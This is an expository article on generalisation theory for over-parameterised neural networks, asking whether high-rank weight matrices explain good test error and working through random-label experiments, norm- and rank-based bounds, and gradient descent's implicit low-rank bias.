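# Do high-rank weight matrices explain why over-parameterised neural networks generalise?

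## The puzzle, and what the rank of a weight matrix measures

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. A network generalises if it also predicts well on examples outside that collection. Many networks are over-parameterised, which means they have more weights than they need to fit the training examples exactly. These networks often do well on new data, although statistical theory long gave reasons to expect them to do badly. Researchers still disagree about why they do well.

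Part of the disagreement is about the weight matrices. Most theory attributes good generalisation to matrices that are small or low in rank, or to how the training algorithm picks a solution. In *Why High-rank Neural Networks Generalize?*, Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical bound that "describes why the models with high-rank weight matrices generalize well".

### Training error, test error and the gap

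Suppose a network learns to sort photographs into ten classes from n labelled photographs. Its training error is the share of those n photographs it gets wrong. Its test error is the share it would get wrong on new photographs from the same source, which researchers estimate using photographs they kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Training directly reduces only the training error, so a guarantee about new data also needs an upper limit on the gap. Theorists call this limit a generalisation bound, and they call it vacuous when it is too loose to rule out any error rate.

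The classical way to get a ceiling is to limit the function class, the set of all functions that the network can compute as its weights vary. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) summarises the older view that no function fits the data if the class is too small, while the training algorithm can pick one that fits accidents of the sample if the class is too large. Test error should therefore fall and then rise as the class grows, following a U-shaped curve. The paper quotes a textbook that says a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

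One common measure of the size of a class is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it grows with the number of weights. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a network with even 100,000 weights should be useless on new data if the VC bounds are anywhere near tight. But by the mid-2010s, the best image classifiers were networks with tens of millions of weights.

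### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) studied this tension experimentally. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one. Nothing in an image then helps to predict its label, so no method can beat 10% accuracy on new images. They trained standard networks on the randomised set with the same settings they had used for the original labels, without weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) or other explicit regularisers.

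| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

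Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training data, and test error rose steadily with the share of false labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, and 91.18% with dropout and weight decay. Its accuracy on new images stayed near 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing.

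The small Inception network has a gap of about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random labels. The architecture, the number of weights and the algorithm are the same in both runs, so a measure that depends only on them has the same value for both and cannot explain the difference. Capacity alone therefore does not explain good test error. The number of weights does not even predict which networks do better on true labels, where the largest of the four does more than 30 points worse than the small Inception.

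Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their cropped CIFAR-10 images have 2,352 numbers each, so 102,352 weights are enough to memorise the 50,000 training images, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception. The proof orders the images along a line and gives each hidden unit a threshold just before one of them. The matrix of hidden-unit outputs is then triangular with no zeros on its diagonal. It therefore has full rank, so the equations for the output weights have a solution whatever the labels are. Full rank makes memorising possible here, but it is the rank of the hidden outputs and not of the weights.

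Not everyone concludes that theory needed rethinking. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that parameter counts were always a poor measure of complexity and that an old bound handles the random-label result. Before seeing the data, give each function h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

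test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

A function that can be described in b bits can have P(h) of about 2⁻ᵇ. With 50,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, a 4,000-bit description gives a ceiling on the error of about 17%. Writing out 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each gives a ceiling of about 1,900%, which is vacuous. The bound therefore depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, which in turn depends on the labels. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that caps the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%, with 95% confidence. So the random-label experiment rules out measures of the whole class, but not measures of the particular function that training finds. The singular values of trained weights could provide such a measure.

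Plotting test error against network size also shows the conflict with the U-shaped curve. As Belkin and colleagues widened a small network trained on handwritten digits, test error fell, rose to a peak near the point where the network could just fit the training set, and fell again, a pattern they called double descent. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in convolutional networks, ResNets and Transformers. It was strongest when some training labels were false; on clean CIFAR-10 labels, their ResNets showed a plateau instead of a peak. Belkin and colleagues' explanation is that a wider network can represent more functions that fit the data, including smoother ones. The cause of the peak in deep networks is still unsettled. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained networks on fully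 random CIFAR-10 labels. Near the peak, they measured a test loss of 8.659 for a single fitted network and 2.303, the same as uniform guessing, for an average over many networks sampled with added noise. They attribute much of the peak to relying on a single fitted network. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and that suitable regularisation should remove it. The peak may therefore be a laboratory effect, but researchers still need to explain why extra width beyond it does no harm.

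### A layer as a matrix

A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed non-linear function φ to each entry, giving φ(Wx + b). A deep network is a chain of such layers. The width of a layer is its number of outputs, so the matrix connecting two layers of width 512 has 262,144 weights.

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ is zero except for the non-negative singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal. Multiplying an input by W therefore rotates or reflects it, scales it along perpendicular directions by σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and rotates or reflects the result. If the singular values are 1, 1 and 1, a ball of radius one stays a ball, but if they are 2, 1 and 0.1, it becomes a flattened ellipsoid. In the second case, two inputs one unit apart along the weakest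 direction come out a tenth of a unit apart. All the measures in the dispute summarise the singular values.

| Measure | Definition | Values 2, 1, 0.1 | Values 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of non-zero singular values | 3 | 3 |
| Spectral norm | largest singular value | 2 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | square root of the sum of squares | √5.01 ≈ 2.24 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Stable rank | sum of squares ÷ largest square | 5.01/4 ≈ 1.25 | 3 |
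| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the scaled values | ≈ 2.14 | 3 |
| Condition number | largest ÷ smallest | 20 | 1 |
| Determinant (absolute value) | product of the singular values | 0.2 | 1 |

The effective rank is e raised to the entropy of the singular values' shares of their sum. For the values 2, 1 and 0.1, which sum to 3.1, the shares are 0.645, 0.323 and 0.032. Their entropy, −Σ p ln p, is 0.7585, so the effective rank is about 2.14. Roy and Vetterli proposed the measure in *The Effective Rank* as a real-valued extension of rank, because rank is a whole number and awkward to minimise.

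Uneven singular values lower stable rank more, because it squares them first. Stable rank lies between 1 and the rank, and it changes continuously with the matrix (*An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, 2015). *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) lists properties of rank that stable rank lacks. For instance, deleting rows and columns from a matrix can raise its stable rank. A diagonal matrix with entries 2, 1, 1 has stable rank 1.5, and deleting the row and column that contain the 2 leaves a block with stable rank 2.

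The determinant exists only for square matrices. For a matrix with more rows than columns, the square root of det(WᵀW) replaces it and again equals the product of the singular values. Unlike the condition number and the two soft versions of rank, the determinant depends on scale. Doubling a 3 by 3 matrix multiplies its determinant by eight but doesn't change its condition number. The determinant also depends on width. A matrix whose singular values all equal 0.9 is perfectly conditioned at any size, but its determinant is 0.73 at width 3 and about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ at width 512.

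### Why exact rank says little

A square matrix filled with independent draws from a Gaussian distribution has full rank with probability one. The first column is non-zero with probability one. The first k columns, with k smaller than the width, span a subspace of at most k dimensions, which has no volume in the full space. The next column therefore has probability zero of landing in that subspace, so each column adds a new direction. The same argument works for rectangular matrices and for any distribution with a density. Networks normally start training from random weights of this kind, so their matrices start at full rank, and ordinary gradient training has no step that sets a singular value to exactly zero.

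Full rank is also easy to produce. Replacing each zero singular value of a matrix with 0.000001 gives the matrix full rank, yet changes its output for any unit-length input by at most a millionth. If the singular values are 2, 1 and 0, this change raises the rank from 2 to 3, while the stable rank stays at 1.25 and the effective rank at 1.89. The condition number becomes two million because the third singular value is so small compared with the first.

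A random full-rank matrix also stretches some directions much more than others. At width 512, with Gaussian entries of variance 1/512, the largest singular value is close to 2 and the stable rank is close to 128. The smallest singular value is of the order of 1/512, so the condition number is usually above 1,000.

Wilson quotes a 2021 argument by Zhang and colleagues that a measure with the same value on natural and randomised data cannot be a good measure of generalisation. Exact rank also fails this test, because the small Inception network that scored 85.75% and the one with the same architecture that memorised random labels almost certainly both had full-rank weights.

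The dispute over rank is about how the singular values are distributed, since both sides can be discussing matrices of exactly the same rank. Studies of implicit regularisation, the training algorithm's own preference for some solutions over others, report that training tends towards matrices in which a few singular values dominate. The Koopman-based bound of Hashimoto and colleagues has determinants in its denominator and shrinks when no singular value is close to zero.

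### From weights to a bound on test error

Both the norm-based bounds and the Koopman-based bound reach test error by way of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a function class can match random signs. Fix the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and toss a fair coin for each, giving signs sᵢ of +1 or −1. Find the function in the class F whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average over all tosses:

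R(F) = average over signs of ( max over f in F of (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) ).

With two inputs, there are four equally likely sign patterns: (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−). A class that can output every combination of +1 and −1 scores 1 on each pattern, so its complexity is 1. A class with only the two constant functions, +1 everywhere and −1 everywhere, scores 1 on the two patterns with equal signs and 0 on the other two, so its complexity is ½. A class with a single function gives the same outputs whatever the signs are, so its complexity is 0.

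Now let the class be all linear functions f(x) = w·x whose weight vector w is no longer than B, and let the two inputs be perpendicular with length one. The best w points along s₁x₁ + s₂x₂, which has length √2 for every sign pattern, so the complexity is B√2/2, or about 0.71B. For n perpendicular unit inputs, the same calculation gives B/√n, which doesn't depend on the number of weights. With 50,000 inputs and B = 10, the complexity is 0.045, even though the class has at least 50,000 adjustable weights. Matching arbitrary signs exactly would require a weight vector of length √50,000, or about 224, which is well over the limit of 10.

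The link to test error is a standard theorem, which Hashimoto and colleagues take from a 2018 textbook by Mohri and colleagues. In Hashimoto and colleagues' slides for the paper it has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + C·R(F) + 3√( ln(1/δ) / n ),

where "error" is a score between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with the network's output, and C is a constant that depends on how steeply it varies. The last term covers an unlucky sample. At n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 it comes to 0.023. (At n = 2 it exceeds 3, so the two-point example illustrates the complexity and guarantees nothing.)

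The proof uses an imaginary second sample of the same size to introduce random signs. Test error is close to the average error on this second sample, so the gap between training and test error is roughly a difference between two averages. Swapping an example in one sample with its partner in the other flips the sign of one term in that difference but doesn't change any probabilities, so we can put a random sign in front of every term. If the functions in a class cannot fit random signs, none of them can have a large gap.

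Zhang and colleagues recognised that their experiment makes this theorem's bound vacuous, because a class of networks that can fit random labels has complexity close to 1. To get a useful bound from the theorem, theorists have to apply it to a smaller class, defined by a limit that trained networks happen to satisfy. One option is to limit the norms of the weight matrices. Hashimoto and colleagues limit how small the determinants may be. The two limits restrict different properties of the singular values.

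### Three claims about high rank

"High-rank networks generalise" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that high-rank networks can generalise. One example is enough to prove it, and almost any successful network is an example if rank means exact rank. The claim is more informative when it is about networks with evenly spread singular values. Hashimoto and colleagues treat it as an observed fact, citing experiments that Goldblum and colleagues published in 2020.

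The claim that high rank causes generalisation is much stronger. To test it, an experimenter would hold the data, the width and the training error fixed, make the singular values more even, and see whether test error falls. A correlation across networks is weaker evidence, because learning rate, width and the difficulty of the data can all affect both the spectrum and the test error. A bound is weaker evidence still, because it only limits how large the gap between training and test error can be. If making the singular values more even lowers the bound from 40% to 20%, the gap itself may still rise from 5% to 10%.

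To answer the original puzzle, high rank would have to explain why extra width does no harm. That requires comparing networks of different sizes, using a quantity that does not get worse as the layers widen. The determinant can get worse. In the example where every singular value is 0.9, the matrix is perfectly conditioned at every width, but its determinant shrinks toward zero as the matrix grows, and a bound with that determinant in its denominator grows without limit unless another factor compensates. Evenly spread singular values could therefore lower test error at every fixed width without explaining the effect of width.

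## 2015 to 2019: error bounds that favour small and low-rank weights

A linear function can have a small generalisation gap however many weights it has, if the norm of its weight vector is limited. From 2015, theorists tried to extend this result to deep networks by limiting the norms of the weight matrices. Most of their bounds do not include rank explicitly, but they still tend to be smaller for low-rank weights, because a matrix's Frobenius norm grows with the number of large singular values.

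In the formulas below, the network has L layers of width h, the training set has n examples, and no input is longer than b. For layer j, Sⱼ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, Fⱼ its Frobenius norm and tⱼ its stable rank. The non-linear function φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the Rademacher complexity of networks by removing the layers one by one. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. The proof starts with the last weight matrix, which multiplies the outputs of the layers below. The network's match with the random signs is therefore this matrix times a single vector, the average of those outputs weighted by the signs. The product's length is at most the matrix's Frobenius norm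 times the vector's length, so the Frobenius norm can be taken out as a factor.

The signed average still contains φ. The ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, and for such functions a standard theorem allows us to drop φ at the cost of a factor of 2. What remains is the original problem with one layer fewer. After L rounds only the inputs are left, and their signed average has an expected length of at most b/√n, because random signs largely cancel. Collecting the factors gives, up to a constant,

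R ≤ 2ᴸ · b · ∏Fⱼ / √n.

The width does not appear, which was the aim. But the factor 2ᴸ is already 1,024 for ten layers. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, removed most of it by peeling the layers inside an exponential function and taking the logarithm at the end. Ten factors of 2 then contribute ln(2¹⁰), or about 7, and tuning a free constant in the proof reduces the dependence on depth to a square root:

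R ≤ b · ( √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 ) · ∏Fⱼ / √n.

For ten layers, the factor in brackets is 4.7. The bound still contains the product of norms, and Golowich and colleagues proved that some such product is generally unavoidable when the only restriction on the class of networks is a limit on each layer's norm. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product alone is at least 2ᴸ.

### Where rank enters

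The definition of stable rank implies that Fⱼ = Sⱼ√tⱼ, so the Frobenius norm grows with the square root of the stable rank when the spectral norm is fixed.

The d by d identity matrix has d singular values equal to 1, so its spectral norm is 1, its stable rank is d, and its Frobenius norm is √d. At width 1,000 the Frobenius norm is 31.6, and the product of the Frobenius norms of ten such layers is (√1,000)¹⁰ = 10¹⁵. If each layer is a rank-one matrix whose nonzero singular value is 1, the product is 1. With 50,000 examples and inputs of length one, the bound of Golowich and colleagues is about 0.02 for the rank-one layers and 2 × 10¹³ for the identity layers.

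Yet a ReLU network made of ten identity layers only sets negative inputs to zero. The bound is so large because it covers every network whose layers have Frobenius norms of up to 31.6. Some of these networks have layers that stretch one direction by 31.6 and reduce all the others to zero, and ten such layers in a row can magnify an input by 10¹⁵. In the peeling proof, the worst hidden layer is always a rank-one matrix of this kind, with all of its Frobenius norm in a single row. Low rank therefore doesn't lower the bound at a fixed Frobenius norm. It helps only at a fixed spectral norm, where a matrix with a higher stable rank needs a larger Frobenius limit, which also allows rank-one matrices that magnify inputs more.

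Limiting only the spectral norms would exclude those matrices, but Golowich and colleagues proved that the complexity of the resulting class can be as large as a constant times b√h · ∏Sⱼ/√n, which grows with width. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that doesn't depend on width and requires a Frobenius limit only for the first layer and spectral limits for the rest. But in the one-layer result behind it, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with B²/ε², where B is the norm limit and ε the target accuracy. For B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is of the order of 100.

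### Bounds that add up the layers' Frobenius norms

Two bounds from 2017 avoid multiplying the Frobenius norms. Both count a training example as an error unless its margin exceeds a threshold γ. The margin is the network's output for the correct label minus its largest output for any other label. The margin alone means little, because multiplying the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. A valid bound has to divide the margin by the norms of the weights, as Nagarajan explains in the doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021).

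Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replaced each weight matrix with the nearest entry in a finite list and worked out how long the lists must be. An error in an early layer grows by at most the spectral norm of each later layer, so the spectral norms multiply. The number of possible networks is the product of the lengths of the lists, and the complexity depends on its logarithm, so the layers' other contributions add. Writing gⱼ for the sum of the lengths of the rows of layer j, and leaving out logarithms, their bound on the gap is

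(b/γ) · ∏Sⱼ · ( Σ(gⱼ/Sⱼ)²ᐟ³ )³ᐟ² / √n.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro reached a similar result by adding noise to the weights, in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017). Their starting point is a general theorem. If random noise in the weights rarely moves the outputs by more than a fraction of γ, the gap is at most 4√( (K + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ), with probability 1 − δ. Here K measures how far the noisy weights are from a distribution chosen before training. With Gaussian noise around zero as that distribution, K is the sum of all the squared weights divided by twice the variance of the noise. The sum of the squared weights is ΣFⱼ², so the squared Frobenius norms add. The spectral norms determine how much noise the network tolerates. The result is

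(b/γ) · ∏Sⱼ · √( L² · h · Σtⱼ / n ),

in which the stable ranks appear explicitly.

The table gives the factor that multiplies b/√n in each bound for ten layers of width 1,000 and a margin of 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 50,000 examples and b = 1, a bound is below 1 only if its factor is below about 224.

| Bound | Rank-one layers, singular value 1 | Identity layers |
|---|---|---|
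| Neyshabur and colleagues | 1,024 | 10¹⁸ |
| Golowich and colleagues | 4.7 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 32 to 1,000 | 31,623 |
| PAC-Bayesian bound | 1,000 | 31,623 |

The result for Bartlett and colleagues is a range because gⱼ depends on whether a rank-one matrix has one non-zero row or a thousand short ones. Adding the Frobenius terms lowers the result for full-rank layers by at least eleven orders of magnitude. The bounds still favour low rank and multiply the spectral norms. The product of these norms is an upper limit on how much the network can magnify a change in its input, and recent norm-based work such as *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still uses it.

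Bartlett and colleagues also tested whether their measure follows the gap in practice. They trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, without weight decay or any other regulariser. During training, the product of the spectral norms correlated closely with the gap, while the ordinary length of the weight vector did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The normalised margins were smaller for random labels than for true ones, so the measure separates a network that has learned from one that has memorised, which exact rank does not. Weight decay made no visible difference to the margins, which is difficult to explain with a theory based on the size of the weights.

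### Compressing a network that filters out noise

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) noted that the margin-based bounds still required more examples than a bound based on the number of parameters. They proposed bounding the error of a smaller network that behaves almost like the trained one.

Their argument is that a layer whose stable rank is much smaller than its width shrinks noise relative to a signal that lies along the layer's strongest direction. Suppose we add a small random vector to the layer's input. The vector has components in all h directions, so the layer multiplies its squared length by F²/h on average. The layer multiplies the signal's squared length by S². The squared length of the noise relative to the signal therefore changes by a factor of F²/(hS²), which is the stable rank divided by the width.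 For a stable rank of 10 and a width of 1,000, the factor is 1/100, so the noise shrinks to a tenth of its relative length. For an identity layer, the factor is 1, so the relative length of the noise doesn't change.

A network that suppresses noise can still work well with errors in its weights. Arora and colleagues compare a weight matrix with a set of random matrices, record one number per comparison, and rebuild an approximate matrix from those numbers. The approximation error acts like random noise, which the later layers mostly filter out. The bound then depends on the number of recorded values instead of the number of weights.

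The saving depends on a quantity called the layer cushion, μⱼ. It is the largest number for which every training input x to the layer satisfies |Wx| ≥ μⱼ · Fⱼ · |x|. A rank-one layer whose inputs all lie along its one strong direction has a cushion of 1. An identity layer of width 1,000 has a cushion of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. A second quantity, the interlayer cushion νⱼ, does the same job for the stretch of network above the layer. Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues (2023), in *Koopman-based generalization bound*, summarise the resulting bound as

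r + ( L · M / (r√n) ) · √( Σ 1/(μⱼ²νⱼ²) ),

where M is the length of the network's longest output and r is the error due to compression. Allowing a larger r makes the first term worse and the second term better.

Low rank can shorten a network's description greatly and still not give a useful bound. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, but if its rank is 10, it is exactly the product of two thin matrices with 20,000 numbers in total. At 8 bits per number and 50,000 examples, the description-length bound quoted by Wilson then limits the gap between training and test error to 105% instead of about 740%. Both values are vacuous because they exceed 100%, and this is only one layer. Arora and colleagues report bounds that are orders of magnitude better than earlier ones, but their guarantee covers the compressed network, not the original.

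Hashimoto and colleagues point out that noise in Arora and colleagues' experiments fades quickly in the higher layers but hardly at all in the lower ones. They see this as a reason to look for a separate theory of the lower layers, and they try to supply one with their Koopman-based bound.

### How the bounds fare on trained networks

In *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024) write that for ordinary dense networks, bounds based on products of Frobenius norms are usually orders of magnitude larger than the generalisation gap. They add that the bounds come closer to being useful for convolutional networks, where each unit has few connections. Researchers have obtained non-vacuous guarantees in other ways. For example, the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) describes training a network with random weights to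 minimise its own PAC-Bayesian bound.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that these bounds can rise while test error falls. This matters because even a loose bound can be informative if it rises and falls with the gap. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits with training sets of different sizes, stopping each time at the same margin. As the training set grew, test error fell, but the weights moved further from their initial values and the product of the spectral norms rose. These increases outweighed the division by √n, so the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayesian bound also rose.

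Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed examples in which no refinement of the norms can make the bound useful. In these examples, a trained classifier does well on new data, but for almost every training set there is another, equally typical data set that the resulting classifier gets almost entirely wrong. A bound that holds for all the classifiers training might produce, on all typical data sets, has to allow for this pairing, so it is close to 100% even though the true test error is close to zero. Rademacher bounds, including the Koopman-based bound, are of this type. The examples don't prove that such bounds fail on every real problem.

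Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings, such as width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. They then tested how well more than 40 measures ranked the networks by their generalisation gap. Many norm-based measures did badly, and some correlated negatively with the gap. The best overall were measures of how far the weights can move before the training error rises.

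This result is compatible with the AlexNet experiment. Bartlett and colleagues compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones, and the gaps between these differ enormously. Jiang and colleagues compared only networks trained on true labels, whose gaps differ much less. A measure can detect memorisation and still be useless for choosing between two good networks. Choosing between good networks matters more for the dispute over rank, because nobody proposes that good networks and memorising networks differ only in the evenness of their singular values.

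### Bounds with rank in the formula

More recently, Pinto and colleagues put rank into the bound directly by limiting both the spectral norm and the rank r of every layer. They first show why peeling cannot account for rank. For a single linear layer with a given spectral norm, the complexity measure used in peeling has the same value whether the matrix may have full rank or only rank one, because a rank-one matrix pointing in the right direction already attains the maximum. They therefore give every output of a layer its own random number, so that a layer scores higher if it can match these numbers across many outputs at once.

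They then use a chain rule for combining layers. It depends on how far apart the outputs of two networks in the class can be, and this distance depends only on the smallest rank among the layers so far. A narrow point in the network thus limits everything after it. In the extreme case, a layer of rank one passes on a single number, and all the later layers together amount to a function of one variable. Their complexity bound is, up to a constant,

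b · Cᴸ · ∏Sⱼ · L · r · √(h/n),

whereas the bound of Golowich and colleagues, for the same class, contains √(L · rᴸ/n). The ranks no longer multiply across layers. The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayesian bound contain √(L³rh/n) on this class, so the new one is smaller only if the rank is below the depth, and only if we ignore Cᴸ. The constant C comes from the chain rule. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, estimate that it is at least 11, which makes Cᴸ about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for ten layers. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that a better proof would remove it.

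Ledent and colleagues combine counting parameters with limiting norms. They split each weight matrix into two parts, one with the singular values above a threshold and one with the rest. The first part has low rank, so it has few free parameters. The second may have full rank, but it is small, so they can bound it using its norm. An exponent p between 0 and 2 sets the balance between the two methods. They divide each singular value by the largest, raise the results to the power p, and add them up. At p = 0 this sum is the rank, and at p = 2 it is the stable rank. Their theorem holds for all values of p at once, so one can choose the best value for each layer after training.

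With p = 0 in every layer, the number of examples needed is about L · Σ(hⱼ + hⱼ₋₁) · rank(Wⱼ), where hⱼ is the width of layer j. For ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, this is two million. Replacing the sum with the total number of weights gives 100 million. The low-rank figure is 50 times smaller, but it is still 40 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively.

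Ledent and colleagues tested how the bounds grow with width on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The networks had three non-linear hidden layers, with widths of 300, 400, 500 or 700. To make the weights low-rank, they put four linear layers before each non-linear one and used the strongest weight decay that still allowed 90% accuracy. The accuracy and the generalisation gap stayed constant as the networks widened. All the bounds grew, but theirs grew more slowly than the competing ones. They left logarithmic factors out of the comparison and set the constant C in Pinto and colleagues' bound to 1 or 2, which favours that bound.

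On CIFAR-10 they trained one convolutional network for each width of the fully connected layers, from 100 to 1,000, and held all spectral norms at 1. For intermediate values of p, their bounds rose up to a width of about 300, stayed roughly level until 700, and rose again from 800. The parameter-counting bound rose throughout. A bound that stays roughly level as the network widens is some progress on the original puzzle. But low rank was part of the design in the MNIST experiment, so that result shows that the bound responds to low rank when it is present, but not whether low rank kept the gap small.

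### Sufficient but not necessary

These theorems all guarantee a small gap if the norms or ranks are small enough relative to the number of examples. They give no information about a network that fails this condition, because its gap can be small even when the upper bound is large.

Low rank does not guarantee a small gap by itself, either; the width or the norms must also be limited. The hidden units in Zhang and colleagues' memorising network differ only in their thresholds, so both of its weight matrices have rank one. But the network needs n hidden units to memorise n examples, and at that width the formula of Ledent and colleagues requires more than 4n examples, so their bound is rightly vacuous.

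Low rank is not necessary either, and the bound of Bartlett and colleagues can be used to prove it. In the bound's general form, gⱼ is the sum of the row lengths of Wⱼ − Mⱼ, where Mⱼ is any reference matrix chosen before seeing the data. The table above uses Mⱼ = 0. For residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest using the identity matrix. Suppose each of ten layers differs from the identity in a single row, by a vector of length 0.1. Every layer then has full rank and a condition number of at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.2. But gⱼ is now 0.1, no spectral norm exceeds 1.1, and the factor in the table falls from 31,623 to about 8. With 50,000 examples, the bound is about 0.04 before constants and logarithms.

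So even a norm-based bound can guarantee a small gap for full-rank, well-conditioned weights if they stay close to matrices chosen in advance. Nagarajan and Kolter's measurements suggest that this condition is harder to meet as the training set grows, at least when those matrices are the network's initial weights.

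## 2017 to 2022: gradient descent's preference for low-rank solutions

Norm-based and rank-based bounds don't explain why training would produce weights with small norms or low rank when the loss penalises neither. From 2017, theorists looked for the explanation in gradient descent itself, starting with models simple enough to solve exactly.

### Linear regression and the shortest solution

Suppose a model with weights (w₁, w₂) has one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The model predicts w₁ + 2w₂, so every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Each step of gradient descent on the squared error adds some multiple of the input vector to the weights. If the weights start at (0, 0), they can only move along the line through the origin and (1, 2), so they end at (1, 2). This is the shortest solution, with length √5 (about 2.24), while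 (5, 0) and (3, 1) have lengths 5 and about 3.16.

The same argument works for any number of examples. Every step adds a combination of the input vectors, so weights that start at zero are always such a combination. Any other exact fit differs from this one by a vector perpendicular to all the inputs, and adding that vector makes the weights longer. The result depends on the starting point. Gradient descent that starts at (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), ends at (3, 1), because no step changes the perpendicular part.

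For linear models, gradient descent starting from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, and the bound for linear functions depends on that norm.

Changing how the model represents its unknowns can change the solution that gradient descent finds. Suppose we write the two weights as squares, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and run gradient descent on u₁ and u₂. The gradient vanishes when both are exactly zero, so we start w₁ and w₂ at 0.001 instead. With very small steps, w₂ grows at twice the percentage rate of w₁, because its coefficient in the model is twice as large. Training ends near (0.05, 2.475). If both weights start at 0.000001, it ends near (0.002, 2.499). As the starting value approaches zero, the result approaches (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) proved in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*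 that the limit has this property for models of this kind, provided that it exists and fits the data.

If we put the two weights on the diagonal of a matrix, they are its singular values. Ordinary regression then gives a matrix of rank two, while gradient descent on the squared form, with the same data and loss, gives one that is nearly rank one.

### Learning a matrix as a product

Most of the research uses matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from some of its entries. The observed entries are the training examples, and the error on the others is the test error. Gradient descent on the entries themselves learns nothing about the unobserved ones, because they have no effect on the training loss and so stay at their starting values.

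Matrix factorisation instead writes the matrix as a product, W = W₂W₁, and runs gradient descent on the two factors. This is a two-layer network without the non-linear function φ. Each number in a factor affects a whole row or column of the product, so fitting the observed entries also changes the unobserved ones. If the factors are full-sized, the product can be any matrix, of any rank.

Gunasekar and colleagues tested the symmetric version, W = UUᵀ, on 50 by 50 matrices. In one experiment, the hidden matrix had rank 2 and they supplied 300 measurements, each a random weighted sum of its entries. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 independent entries, so many matrices fit the measurements. Gradient descent with small steps and small initial weights still recovered the hidden matrix well, even when U had 50 columns instead of the two that a rank-2 matrix needs.

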